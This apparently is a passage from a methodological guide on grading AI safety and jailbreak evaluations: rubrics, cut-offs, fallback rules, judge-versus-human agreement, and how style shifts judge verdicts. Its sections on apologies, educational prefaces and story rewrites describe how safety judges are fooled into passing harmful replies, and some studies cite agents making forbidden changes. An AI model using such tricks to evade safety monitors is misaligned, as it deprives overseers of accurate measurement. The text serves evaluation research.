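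A judge can misapply even an explicit rubric item. Under the StrongREJECT rubric, the judge first decides whether the model refused. A refusal scores zero, and the judge rates any other reply on how convincing and specific it is. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), a small judge, Gemma-2-9B-it, marked about 30% of outright refusals as "not refused". It then rated one polite refusal to write a sexist email as highly convincing and fairly specific, so it scored 0.875 out of 1 and counted as a successful attack.

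*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) compares StrongREJECT's prompt, which tells the judge to treat irrelevant or non-specific replies as refusals, with an older prompt that lacks this rule. On a five-point scale, judges using the older prompt gave irrelevant replies an average maximum score of 4.41 and replies that merely repeated the request 4.66. Adding one sentence to the prompt fixes both problems. Empty promises like the "step-by-step guide" are harder to fix, because judges tended to overrate them whatever the prompt.

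### Scales, cut-offs and worked examples

Many rubrics use a numeric score instead of a verdict. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models score the same items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. If the choice of scale had no effect on a judge's ratings, its scores would match exactly after rescaling, and the intraclass correlation, a measure of absolute agreement, would be 1. The correlation averaged 0.95 on a toxicity benchmark but 0.74 on the open-ended conversations of MT-Bench.

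Agreement with twelve human raters on 150 pooled items was highest on the 0–5 scale, at 0.853, compared with 0.840 for 0–100 and 0.805 for 0–10. These differences are modest and the best scale varied by benchmark, so they are only a mild reason to prefer 0–5. They are a much stronger reason not to divide a score out of 100 by 20 and compare it with a score out of 5.

To report a failure rate, a team must then choose a cut-off, and the choice can create or abolish an effect. Suppose that a judge scores 100 replies per condition:

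| | Score 0 | Score 0.5 | Score 1 | Failure rate, cut-off above 0.25 | Failure rate, cut-off above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 10 | 30 | 40% | 30% |
| Treated | 60 | 30 | 10 | 40% | 10% |

The intervention has made harmful replies less complete without making refusals more common. The failure rate stays the same with the lower cut-off and falls by two thirds with the higher one. Both results are fair descriptions, but a team that picks its cut-off after seeing the table will be tempted to report only the second. Using the lower cut-off for the baseline and the higher one for the treated replies gives a fall of 30 points, which is meaningless because the two rates define failure differently.

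The definition of failure also needs a rule for scores exactly on the threshold. Wu and colleagues count a reply as a jailbreak if it scores above 0.25, so they don't count a reply that scores exactly 0.25, which their scale describes as "minimally actionable". A threshold of "0.25 or more" would count it. Human labels need a similar rule when three categories have to be reduced to two. The comparison of six jailbreak graders used a dataset with the labels failed, partially successful and successful, and counted partially successful replies as jailbreaks.

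Converting middle verdicts to one extreme or the other can distort a result. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of AI agents' tool use, let judges answer 0, 0.5 or 1. Converting every 0.5 to a 0 or a 1 produced a ranking of the judges that was essentially unrelated to the original, with a rank correlation of 0.03. However, the conversion always changed a 0.5 to the correct answer, so judges that often answered 0.5 gained up to 13 points. The case is better evidence about that particular conversion than about middle verdicts in general, but keeping the original three-level scores makes it possible to spot such an artefact.

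Worked examples in the prompt are a common way to clarify vague rubric levels, but there is little evidence that they help. For the final scoring step of their method, Wu and colleagues tried a continuous scale with and without examples and a five-level scale with examples. None of the three versions was best throughout. If a rubric includes examples, they are part of the instrument, so both conditions need the same ones.

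### What an answer key does

The most encouraging result about rubrics comes from school exams. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered the questions and then graded all the answers against whatever scoring standard the exam board had published. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, while differences between judges explained 0.2%. Each judge's average mark differed from the mean across judges by no more than 1.2% of full marks, and more expensive judges did no better.

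(The judge's share of more than 94% on MT-Bench, from Zhu and colleagues, concerned a model's average over all the questions, after averaging had removed most of the variation between them, so the two percentages are shares of different totals.)

Lin then removed parts of the rubric for twelve of the questions. Removing the criteria and levels but keeping the official answer barely changed agreement between judges, with an intraclass correlation of 0.888 against 0.880 for the full rubric. Removing the official answer as well cut the correlation to 0.628 and raised the average score by 7.4% of full marks. Agreement stayed high on questions that a judge could solve for itself, such as one in mathematics, but not on the others.

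Safety judgements are probably harder than marking exam questions with official answers, because a harmful request can have many useful answers and benchmarks seldom supply a model answer for every judge to mark against. A jailbroken model may also refuse, help and moralise in the same paragraph, whereas students try to answer the question. Lin's essay results hint at the difficulty. Whatever the rubric contained, the six writers' scores differed by at most 4% of full marks, and without a human marker it is unclear whether the essays were equally good or the judges could not separate them. For the same reason, the study establishes consistency more firmly than correctness.

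*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang et al., 2025) provides the nearest equivalent of an answer key for harmful requests. For each of 200 questions, it lists the specific things and actions that a helpful answer would have to contain, with an average of 4.3 points per question. Six safety experts reviewed the lists. The judge only checks which points appear in the reply. This cut the variance between three judge models by at least 76% compared with other scoring systems.

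The best jailbreak in their tests scored about 30%, while some methods were reported to score more than 90% on earlier benchmarks. The new score is the average share of points that replies cover, whereas the older scores are the share of requests judged successful, so comparing them fails the first requirement of Chouldechova and colleagues. The requests also differ, so the whole drop can't be attributed to exaggeration in the earlier results.

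An answer key takes a lot of work to write and commits the grading to one idea of what counts as help, so a reply that helps in an unforeseen way may earn no points. Answer keys suit experiments that reuse the same requests many times, as most comparisons of interventions do.

### Empty, cut-off, off-topic and unreadable outputs

Some outputs don't fit any rubric, and their scores usually depend on code written in a hurry. The 22-point swing in *Same Outputs, Different Scores* came from changing only the fallback for unreadable answers on a benchmark about faults in industrial parts. When the benchmark's script finds no answer letter, it picks the option whose spelling is closest to the reply. One model, asked whether a part was defective, replied "The object is a nail." The script matched that to "Yes" and marked it correct.

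Blinded readers of 110 such replies found that the model had committed to an option in only 23%, yet the script marked 72% correct. Marking every unreadable reply wrong would underestimate accuracy, because the model had stated the right answer in words in 17% of these cases. Even when a reasoning model always gave a letter, its score depended on which letter the script kept. It scored 78.4% when the script kept the last letter in the reply and 68.9% when it kept the first, because the model tended to recite the options before choosing.

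*Same Outputs, Different Scores* recommends publishing the share of outputs that reach the fallback, along with results under at least two rules. That share matters even more when comparing interventions, because the treatment can change it. For example, with 200 outputs per condition, there might be 60 failures and 10 unreadable outputs at baseline, then 30 failures and 40 unreadable outputs after treatment.

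| Treatment of unreadable outputs | Baseline | Treated | Measured effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as passes | 30.0% | 15.0% | −15.0 |
| Leave out | 31.6% | 18.8% | −12.8 |
| Count as failures | 35.0% | 35.0% | 0.0 |

Here the team needs to examine the 50 unreadable outputs before it can claim anything. If the last row had also shown a large fall, that would not have been necessary.

The following rules suit a criterion of usable harmful help. They apply to every condition alike:

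| Output | Rule |
|---|---|
| Empty reply | Retry technical errors a fixed number of times. Count a reply that is still empty as a pass, and report how many there were. |
| Reply cut off by a length limit | Set the same limit for all conditions and grade the text that is there. If many replies hit the limit, raise it and generate them all again. |
| Off-topic or incoherent reply | Count as a pass, even without a refusal, and report the number. |
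| Answer that the code cannot read | Send it to one fixed reader, a model or a person. If the reader finds no answer, record "no answer". Never guess. |
| Missing or malformed verdict from the judge | Retry, then give the output to a person who doesn't know its condition. |

Under a refusal criterion, blank and incoherent replies need their own category, since they are neither refusals nor compliance. Reporting how many there are helps catch an intervention that lowers the failure rate by breaking the model.

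Length limits need care because a reply's length may itself affect how judges score it. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding by HarmBench's developers that the measured success rate falls as replies get longer. They suspect that the judge's error rates change with length, because extra text at the end rarely makes a harmful reply harmless.

Missing verdicts are easy to overlook because the output looks fine. In Zhang's experiment, 4.6% of the judge's verdicts were unreadable. Leaving them out or counting them as safe made little difference, but counting them as harmful more than doubled the range of results for MiniMax M2, one of the safest models, from 4.2 to 8.8 points.

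### A checklist to complete before scoring

A team should draft the rubric on pilot outputs from every condition, set those outputs aside, and freeze the text before scoring the rest. The frozen document should contain:

1. The failure criterion in one or two sentences, with the harm it is supposed to capture.
2. The unit that can fail (a reply, a request or a whole conversation), the number of replies per request, and the rule for combining them.
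3. The version of the request that the grader sees. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, found that showing a grader the original request instead of the attacker's disguised one changed the result by 71 to 87 points on the same saved outputs.
4. Rulings on the awkward cases: a refusal followed by help, a promise with no content, encouragement without a method, wrong instructions, and harmful material that doesn't answer the request.
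5. The scale, a description of each level, the cut-off, and the side on which a tie falls.
6. Any worked examples, reference answers or lists of required points, in full.
7. The rules for empty, cut-off, off-topic and unreadable outputs, and for missing verdicts.
8. The complete judge prompt, the exact version of the judge model and its settings, or the code of the rule check.
9. The date of the freeze, and a commitment to rescore every condition from the beginning if anything above changes.

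## Measuring how far graders disagree on the same outputs

Two graders can score differently even when both use the same frozen rubric. To measure how much they differ, a team has to give them identical outputs. If each grader scores a different batch of replies, differences between the batches get mixed up with differences between the graders.

Researchers can measure disagreement by running each candidate grader on the same saved outputs. These need to come from every condition, because a grader that is accurate on an undefended model's replies may be inaccurate on a defended model's. Researchers also need to keep the individual verdicts, since totals don't show which outputs the graders disagree on. They can then compare each grader with at least two people who apply the failure criterion to a random sample without seeing the condition or any grader's verdict.

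*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* used a small version of this procedure to choose among four judges, with outputs from both defended and undefended models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar comparison for JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak benchmark. Its developers tried several candidate judges, including a phrase-matching rule and GPT-4, on 200 jailbreak prompts and replies. They picked Llama 3 70B partly for its low false positive rate, knowing that this might lower the measured success of every attack. That choice is cautious for measuring attacks, but a team testing a defence may prefer a grader that misses fewer failures, because each miss makes the defended model look safer.

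### What agreement and kappa leave out

The simplest way to compare two graders is percentage agreement, the share of outputs on which they give the same verdict. Suppose a rule check and a model judge both score 200 saved outputs:

| | Judge flags a failure | Judge passes the output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule flags a failure | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Rule passes the output | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

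The rule and the judge agree on 180 of 200 outputs (90%), yet the failure rate is 20% by the rule and 10% by the judge. If a team scored its baseline with the rule and its treated outputs with the judge, an intervention that did nothing would appear to halve the failure rate.

The gap between the two graders' flag rates is the number of outputs that only the rule flags minus the number that only the judge flags, divided by the total. Here that is (20 − 0)/200, or 10 points. Percentage agreement depends on the sum of those two counts, so it doesn't show how the disagreements split. If the 20 disagreements had split evenly, agreement would still be 90%, but both graders would flag 15% of outputs. So 90% agreement guarantees only that the two rates are within 10 points of each other, and many interventions have smaller effects than that.

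For Cohen's kappa, chance agreement is what two graders would reach if each flagged outputs at its own rate without reading them:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here the graders would both flag 20% × 10% = 2% of outputs by chance and both pass 80% × 90% = 72%, so chance agreement is 74% and kappa is (0.90 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74) = 0.62. With the even split, kappa is 0.61, so kappa is no better than percentage agreement at distinguishing a harmless pattern of disagreement from a harmful one. McNemar's test is better for this because it compares the two disagreement cells directly. Its statistic is the squared difference between the two cells divided by their sum, which is 20 for the table and 0 for the even split. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

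The same thing happens with real data. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) took 10,276 cases in which a hint planted in a question had changed a model's answer, and had graders decide whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. One grader was a pipeline of phrase patterns backed by a panel of three models, and another was Claude Sonnet 4.

| Type of hint | Acknowledged, pipeline only | Acknowledged, Sonnet only | Agreement | Kappa | Pipeline's rate minus Sonnet's (points) |
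|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 432 | 141 | 82.3% | 0.35 | +9.0 |
| Grader | 313 | 230 | 80.8% | 0.42 | +2.9 |
| Metadata | 151 | 297 | 70.7% | 0.36 | −9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 883 | 2 | 56.5% | 0.06 | +43.4 |

The graders agreed slightly more often on "unethical" hints than on "grader" hints, but the gap between their rates was three times as large for "unethical" hints. Kappa was almost the same for "unethical" and "metadata" hints, although the pipeline was the more generous grader on one type and the stricter on the other.

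Kappa's second drawback for comparing conditions is that it changes with the failure rate. The table compares a hypothetical judge, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, against flawless human labels. The last column shows precision, the share of the judge's flags that are right.

| Real failure rate | Agreement with humans | Kappa | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 90% |
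| 5% | 90% | 0.43 | 32% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.14 | 8% |

An intervention that cut failures from 50% to 5% would nearly halve the judge's kappa even if the judge didn't change. On the verbal scale that Young uses, the judge's agreement with people would be "moderate" in the second row and "slight" in the third. Percentage agreement is constant in this table only because the two error rates are equal, and it would also change with the failure rate if they differed.

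A comparison of conditions therefore needs the true and false positive rates. These rates determine the measured effect, and they don't depend on how common failures are, as long as neither failures nor acceptable outputs become harder or easier to grade. With these rates and the failure rate, one can calculate agreement, kappa and precision, but agreement or kappa alone isn't enough to calculate the two rates.

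The true positive rate is the harder rate to estimate when failures are rare. In a random sample of 200 outputs with a 5% failure rate, only about 10 are failures, and a grader that catches 9 of them could have a true positive rate from about 60% to 98%. It helps to have people label extra outputs that the grader flagged, as long as they also label some that it passed and the analyst weights each group by its share of all outputs.

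### How far the reported rates move

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four graders on 596 completions that HarmBench's developers had collected to validate their own classifier. Three people had labelled each completion, and Gao took the majority verdict as correct. The classifier was the HarmBench one. The three model judges were small open models with a short rubric. The paper reports precision and recall (another name for the true positive rate), and the last two columns follow from its figures:

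| Grader | Precision | True positive rate | False positive rate | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 1% | 3% |

The measured failure rate on the same text is 53% or 3%, depending on the grader. The smallest Qwen model is fairly precise, with 16 of its 18 flags correct, but it misses 94% of the failures. If it graded both conditions of an experiment that cut the real failure rate by 30 points, the measured rate would fall by less than 2 points.

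Gao suggests multiplying a reported rate by the judge's precision. For the classifier this gives 44%, close to the human rate of 45%. As Gao acknowledges, the correction doesn't work for the Qwen judges, because it removes false alarms but doesn't add back the failures they missed. Precision also falls as failures become rarer, so precision measured on the baseline would be too high for the treated condition.

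The judges in this test were weak by current standards, and Gao didn't tune their prompts, so their low true positive rates may not be typical of model judges. But much stronger models also differ widely. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), five recent models judged the same 6,840 attack attempts and flagged between 20.0% and 66.5% of them.

A model judge can also disagree sharply with a check against the known correct answer. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran AI agents through 2,160 customer-service episodes for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. One grader compared the final state of the database with the correct one. The other, GPT-4.1 mini, read the transcript. The judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of episodes, but it agreed with the database check on only 56.2%. It passed 929 episodes that the database check failed,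 and failed only 17 that the check passed. The failure rate was therefore 46.6% by the database check and 4.4% by the judge.

Human labels on 120 of the episodes favoured the database check. Its verdict on whether the agent had handled the task correctly matched the human verdict in an estimated 81.8% of all episodes, against 58.4% for the judge. Im then tried a much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without the company's policy document. Without the document, Sol caught 5 of 11 forbidden database changes and wrongly failed 11 of 55 fully correct episodes. With it, Sol caught all 11 but wrongly failed 40 of the 55. A team that tested only whether its judge catches failures would have picked the version with the document.

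### A cheaper check, and what it can miss

Human labels are expensive, so it helps to know where they are most needed. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a two-phase check and tries it on Garak, an open-source scanner that runs prepared attacks on a model and reports how many succeed. In the first phase, the researchers ran 25 attack categories on three models and scored about 23,000 replies twice, once with Garak's built-in graders, most of which are rule-based, and once with a Grok-4.1 judge. They flagged any category in which the two disagreed on more than 5% of replies.

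Of the 25 categories, 22 met that threshold. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the "continuation" category to 97% in "misleading", and in six categories the graders disagreed more often than they agreed.

In the second phase, another model, GPT-5.2, worked through a series of checks on each reply in the flagged categories and gave a verdict without seeing the earlier ones. Measured against this verifier, the built-in graders were right 72% of the time and the Grok judge 89%. The average conceals a lot:

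| Attack category | Built-in grader | Grok-4.1 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware generation | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Topic | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Tree of attacks (TAP) | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Leak replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |

The built-in grader did better in four of the 22 categories, including those in the last two rows. Erez and colleagues suspect that the categories where both graders do badly, such as "topic", have ambiguous definitions of success. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% when they replaced 17 of the 22 built-in graders.

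The verifier is another language model, so these accuracies are rates of agreement between models. One researcher labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with the verifier on 93% of them. This is reassuring overall, but the sample has only a handful of replies per category.

The first phase is limited too, because it can't detect mistakes that both graders make. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four published safety judges with human labels on 6,642 outputs from attacks on four models. For several of the requests, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. A team that uses disagreement to decide where to label should therefore also label some outputs on which its graders agree.

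That study's main finding was that the judges' accuracy was close to chance on a set balanced between harmful and harmless outputs. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of one model's replies to unmodified requests and 58% of another's. In Gao's test, the same classifier was right 90% of the time.

Much of that difference probably comes from the choice of outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used human labels only for outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. Its labellers also counted partial compliance and unworkable instructions as harmful, so some of the judges' "errors" may reflect a different definition of failure. The coin-flip result is best read as a warning about contested outputs, and it provides little evidence about how many failures judges miss in other outputs. Still, a classifier's accuracy on its developers'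 validation set is a poor predictor of its accuracy in someone else's experiment.

### Whether rankings survive a change of grader

People often defend imperfect graders by arguing that the absolute rates may be wrong but the better intervention still scores better. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this unusually directly, by applying several safety-training methods to the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and scoring the results with six judges. The table shows the drop in failure rate, in percentage points, for three of the methods as scored by five of the judges on 785 conversations built from HarmBench requests. The first method trains the model on examples of safe dialogue. The second, X-Boundary, alters the model's internal representations of harmful content. The third, which the researchers devised, trains the model to state a decision to comply or refuse before it replies.

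| Grader | Safe-dialogue training | X-Boundary | Decision before reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 17.0 | 32.5 | 37.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.5 | 24.7 | 28.5 |
| StrongREJECT | 14.8 | 26.0 | 27.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.6 | 0.2 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 15.7 | 7.0 | 52.4 |

The third method ranks first under every grader, though its measured effect ranges from 18 to 52 points. Second place depends on the grader, because X-Boundary is a strong defence under the first three graders and has almost no effect under Llama Guard 3. Ma and colleagues conclude that differences between judges shift all methods' scores together and leave the ranking essentially unchanged, which is accurate for first place but overstated for the rest.

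These figures also show how mixing graders could change the measured effect of a real intervention. If Qwen3Guard scored the untrained model and StrongREJECT scored the X-Boundary model, the measured failure rate would fall from 53.8% to 1.7%. If Llama Guard 3 scored the untrained model and Qwen3Guard scored the X-Boundary model, it would rise from 18.1% to 46.8%.

Elsewhere, rankings have changed little between judges. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems for robots recognise and respond to risks, had two other judges rescore the saved responses of five models. No score changed by more than 1.5 points, and the only models that changed places had original scores within 1.9 points of each other. All the judges used the same reference answers and detailed criteria, which probably explains much of the stability.

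The direction of an effect can hold across graders even when they agree less closely on levels. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) tests whether adding a decoy image to a disguised request makes a defence work better. Four judges scored the same stored replies, and in the condition where they disagreed most, the attack success rates from their scores differed by a factor of two to four. They disagreed on whether a reply counts as a success if it gives the working outline of an attack but leaves out the harmful part. But under every judge's scores, the decoy produced a significant reduction in successful attacks.

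Other results are mixed. In *VEILED-SH* (2026), a test of how systems respond to veiled signs of self-harm, three judges gave rates that differed by 0.5 to 7.8 points on the same responses. The broad pattern held, but one judge put DeepSeek above Grok for several user profiles and the others did not. *FUSE* (2026), which measures dangerous capabilities, used GPT-4o mini as its main judge. That judge's ranking of models correlated with the ranking by the average of five judges at 0.988 for resistance to attacks and 0.776 for harm in the outputs. It also scored models from its own family higher than the other judges did.

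Self-judging also affected the ranking in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026). The models' order stayed the same when the researchers dropped any one judge from their panel, but GPT-5.5 rose from third place to second when it was the only judge of its own answers.

Rankings are least stable in the middle. Zhang extended the experiment on judge prompts by dividing the twelve prompts among three judge models. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair, averaged 0.74 between configurations, compared with 0.89 when one judge model used all the prompts. Five of the 15 pairs of models changed order in more than half of the resampled datasets, up from three. Each judge model had its own prompts, so the drop in agreement isn't due to the judge model alone. With a single judge model, DeepSeek V3 ranked least safe under all twelve prompts, while the order of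 GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 was close to arbitrary.

Young found larger reversals, between models that were not nearly tied. The pipeline ranked Qwen3.5-27B first of twelve models and OLMo-3.1-32B ninth, while Sonnet ranked them seventh and third. Young attributes the reversals to the graders' different standards. The phrase patterns match any mention of the hint, while the Sonnet judge was meant to look for signs that the model relied on it.

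Correcting for a judge's errors can also reorder a ranking. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the most successful attack was Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 slight variations of a request until one gets through. Because it makes so many attempts, it collects many false positives. After the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision on its outputs, Best-of-N came last.

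When graders share a definition of failure, an intervention with a large lead under one grader usually leads under another too, though the size of the lead often changes. A narrow lead under one grader is weak evidence that the intervention is better.

### When the human labels disagree

All of these checks treat human labels as correct, but people disagree about the same outputs too. In Im's study, two people labelled 120 episodes on three questions. They agreed on whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 84.2% of episodes (kappa 0.69), and on whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone in 75.0% (kappa 0.48).

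The third question, whether the agent had complied with company policy, was the hardest. The labellers agreed on only 65.0% of episodes, so they met to agree on the criterion, then separately relabelled every episode. Agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa was still only 0.31 because both labellers now called more episodes compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance to about 63%. Gao describes an extreme case, an audit of 80 replies in which nearly every correct label was "harmful". The two annotators agreed on 75 of the 80, and Gao omitted kappa as uninformative.

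Disagreement between labellers limits how good any grader can look. If two people each mislabel a share e of the outputs, independently of one another, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

Agreement of 84.2% between two labellers implies that each mislabels about 9% of outputs, so even a perfect grader would match either of them only 91% of the time. At 74.2% agreement, that limit falls to about 85%. Labellers may share misunderstandings, in which case their agreement overstates their accuracy.

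Having people discuss their disagreements and settle on a joint label raises the maximum agreement a grader can reach with human labels, but it may also let the more confident person decide. Im's labellers settled 80 of 360 labels this way. Im then repeated the comparison using only the labels on which the two had agreed independently. The database check still beat the transcript judge on task handling and database changes. The graders' order on policy compliance changed, and Im draws no conclusion about that order. On policy compliance, none of the four automatic graders matched people more often than a rule that calls every episode compliant.

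Labelling mistakes most distort the share of failures a grader appears to catch when failures are rare. Suppose a labeller catches every real failure but wrongly marks 2% of acceptable outputs as failures, and a team uses these labels to check a perfect grader on 1,000 outputs per condition. At baseline there are 200 real failures and 16 false ones, so the grader appears to catch 93% of failures. After treatment there are 20 real failures and about 20 false ones, so it appears to catch only half. The team would wrongly conclude that the grader performs worse on treated outputs, when the errors are in the labels. A second person can prevent this by rereading everything the first marked as a failure, which in the treated condition means only about 40 outputs.

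## Checking that a shared grader treats every condition alike

An intervention usually changes more than how often a model fails. Safety training may also make replies shorter, more apologetic or more heavily formatted, and those changes can affect a grader's scores even when the harm is the same. A shared grader's error rates can therefore differ between conditions, which distorts the measured effect and can reverse its sign when the true effect is small.

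Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured how often a fixed judge's errors differ between successive versions of an AI agent. Three judge models assessed code patches that 20 pairs of agent versions wrote for 250 software issues, with the projects' own tests as the reference. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and version pair, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two versions. The judges also accepted more faulty patches from more capable agents, perhaps because a strong agent's failures look more like working code. In a smaller test with two customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point gap because it penalised a procedural habit that the official scoring ignores.

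Some teams monitor a judge by having it rescore a fixed set of labelled outputs from time to time. This detects changes in the judge, but as Li points out, it can't detect mistakes the judge makes only on outputs from a new version of the model it scores, because the fixed set contains none of them.

### Tone and format

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four safety classifiers on 100 replies, half of them harmful. They had a language model rewrite each reply as a bulleted list, in a formal news tone and as a story. People then labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the old labels, and the two sets of labels agreed at least 99% of the time. The story style caused the largest changes:

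| Classifier | Failures missed, original | Failures missed, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

These rates imply that the HarmBench classifier flagged 55 of the original replies and 39 of the stories. With that classifier, an intervention that only made the model write stories would appear to lower the failure rate by 16 points. Llama Guard 3 flagged 54 originals and 58 stories, so with it the same intervention would appear to raise the failure rate by 4 points.

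Storytelling is an extreme change of style, and the increase from 12% to 36% means 18 missed failures instead of 6 among 50 harmful replies. Bulleted lists slightly improved the accuracy of all four classifiers.

Smaller changes have smaller effects, and they barely affect most judges' verdicts. *Style Over Substance* added fixed sentences before or after 600 saved replies without changing the replies themselves. Pure commentary, such as a disclaimer or a moralising remark, changed 2.1% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. It changed 0.6% or less for each of the other language-model judges.

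Added sentences changed more verdicts when they made a new claim. When a preface gave the harmful text a legitimate educational purpose, Llama Guard 4 passed 12.3% of the harmful replies it had correctly flagged before. The same preface changed only 1.0% of GPT-4o mini's verdicts. No addition changed more than 1.2% of the verdicts from another safety classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. That is less than the 1.5% of replies on which its verdict varied when it graded the same text repeatedly.

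The direction of these effects is hard to guess, and a more cautious tone doesn't always make a model look safer. A moralising ending led Llama Guard 4 to flag 16 harmful replies that it had previously passed, and to pass none that it had flagged.

### Apologies and hedging

Apologies need a separate check because safety training tends to produce them. Models usually apologise when they refuse, so a judge can learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety.

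In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested eleven judges from five model families. They paired each reply with a copy of itself that began with an apology and asked the judges which was safer. The right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points, while Command R preferred the original by 49. Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

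Those numbers overstate the problem for most experiments, because a judge comparing two nearly identical replies has little else to go on. In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared replies from two different models and added the apology to every reply from one of them. The win rate moved by up to 15 points, and by more than 2 points for nine of the eleven judges. Shifts of this size are still larger than many real differences between models.

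Judges that grade one reply at a time can make the same mistake. *Style Over Substance* found that adding a brief refusal before an unchanged harmful answer led GPT-4o mini to pass 19.9% of the replies it had correctly flagged. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed only 0.4%. Adding a preface of hedged ethical reflection changed 4.8% of GPT-4o mini's verdicts, although the evidence for this effect is weaker.

The effect of the brief refusal also depended on which model wrote the reply. GPT-4o mini changed its verdict on 39% of Vicuna's replies and 26% of Llama 2's, but only 8% of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. So even if two models apologised equally often, the apologies could distort a comparison between them.

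Asking the judge three times and taking the majority verdict only lowered the share of changed verdicts from 19.9% to 18.2%. Using a different rubric with the same judge model lowered it to 1.7%. The new prompt was shorter and told the judge to ignore tone and framing and grade only specific, actionable harm. The original prompt had included a similar instruction and even a warning about refusals followed by harmful detail, but these did not keep the verdicts consistent.

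### Length

The evidence is mixed on the common worry that judges favour longer replies. Earlier studies found that they do. But when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model reword replies at greater length without changing their meaning, no judge's win rates moved by more than 2.5 points. They suggest that the long answers in the earlier studies may also have been better.

Length matters more for classifiers that score a reply as the model produces it and raise an alarm once the score crosses a threshold, because every extra sentence is another chance to cross it. *TRACE* (2026) compared two such detectors. On one dataset, most of each detector's false alarms came from the longest fifth of the safe replies, so a long safe reply was more than four times as likely to trigger one as the average shorter safe reply. An intervention that taught a model to explain its refusals at length would look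 worse under these detectors even if every refusal was sound.

### Incoherent output

Some interventions damage the text a model produces. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), researchers altered the internal processing of Llama 3.1 8B and sent it harmful requests. One alteration lowered the refusal rate from 97.4% to 49.8%. Only 18.8% of the replies got past the model's safeguards, up from 1.0%, and another 31.3% were degenerate, up from 1.6%. A grader that only checks for a list of refusal phrases would count both kinds of reply as failures and report a failure rate of about 50%.

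The opposite distortion can occur when a defence works by making the model incoherent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites Circuit Breakers, which trains models to produce meaningless text in response to unsafe requests. The paper suggests that such text may confuse judges further, but it tested no defences of this kind. A team that studies such a defence needs its own human labels for the meaningless replies.

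A separate category for gibberish replies also helps. The grading prompt in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) has one label for gibberish and another for gibberish that contains harmful material.

### Which failures remain

A grader's error rate can differ between conditions even when the style of the outputs doesn't change. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judge accuracy depended on the topic, the model and the type of attack, and these effects interacted. The same attack could produce outputs that were hard to judge with one model and easier to judge with another. A team therefore can't look up a judge's accuracy for an attack and assume it applies to a newly trained model.

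Suppose a baseline contains 50 malicious code failures and 50 disinformation failures, and the judge catches 48 of the first group and 30 of the second. An intervention that eliminates the code failures lowers the number of flagged failures by 48, while one that eliminates the disinformation failures lowers it by 30, although each removes 50 real failures. The judge's true positive rate for each topic is the same in every condition, but its overall rate changes because the mix of failures changes.

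Real judges could plausibly show this pattern. In *Style Over Substance*, the brief refusal changed GPT-4o mini's verdict on 46% of the disinformation replies and on none of the 17 about malware or hacking.

### A judge's preference for its own family

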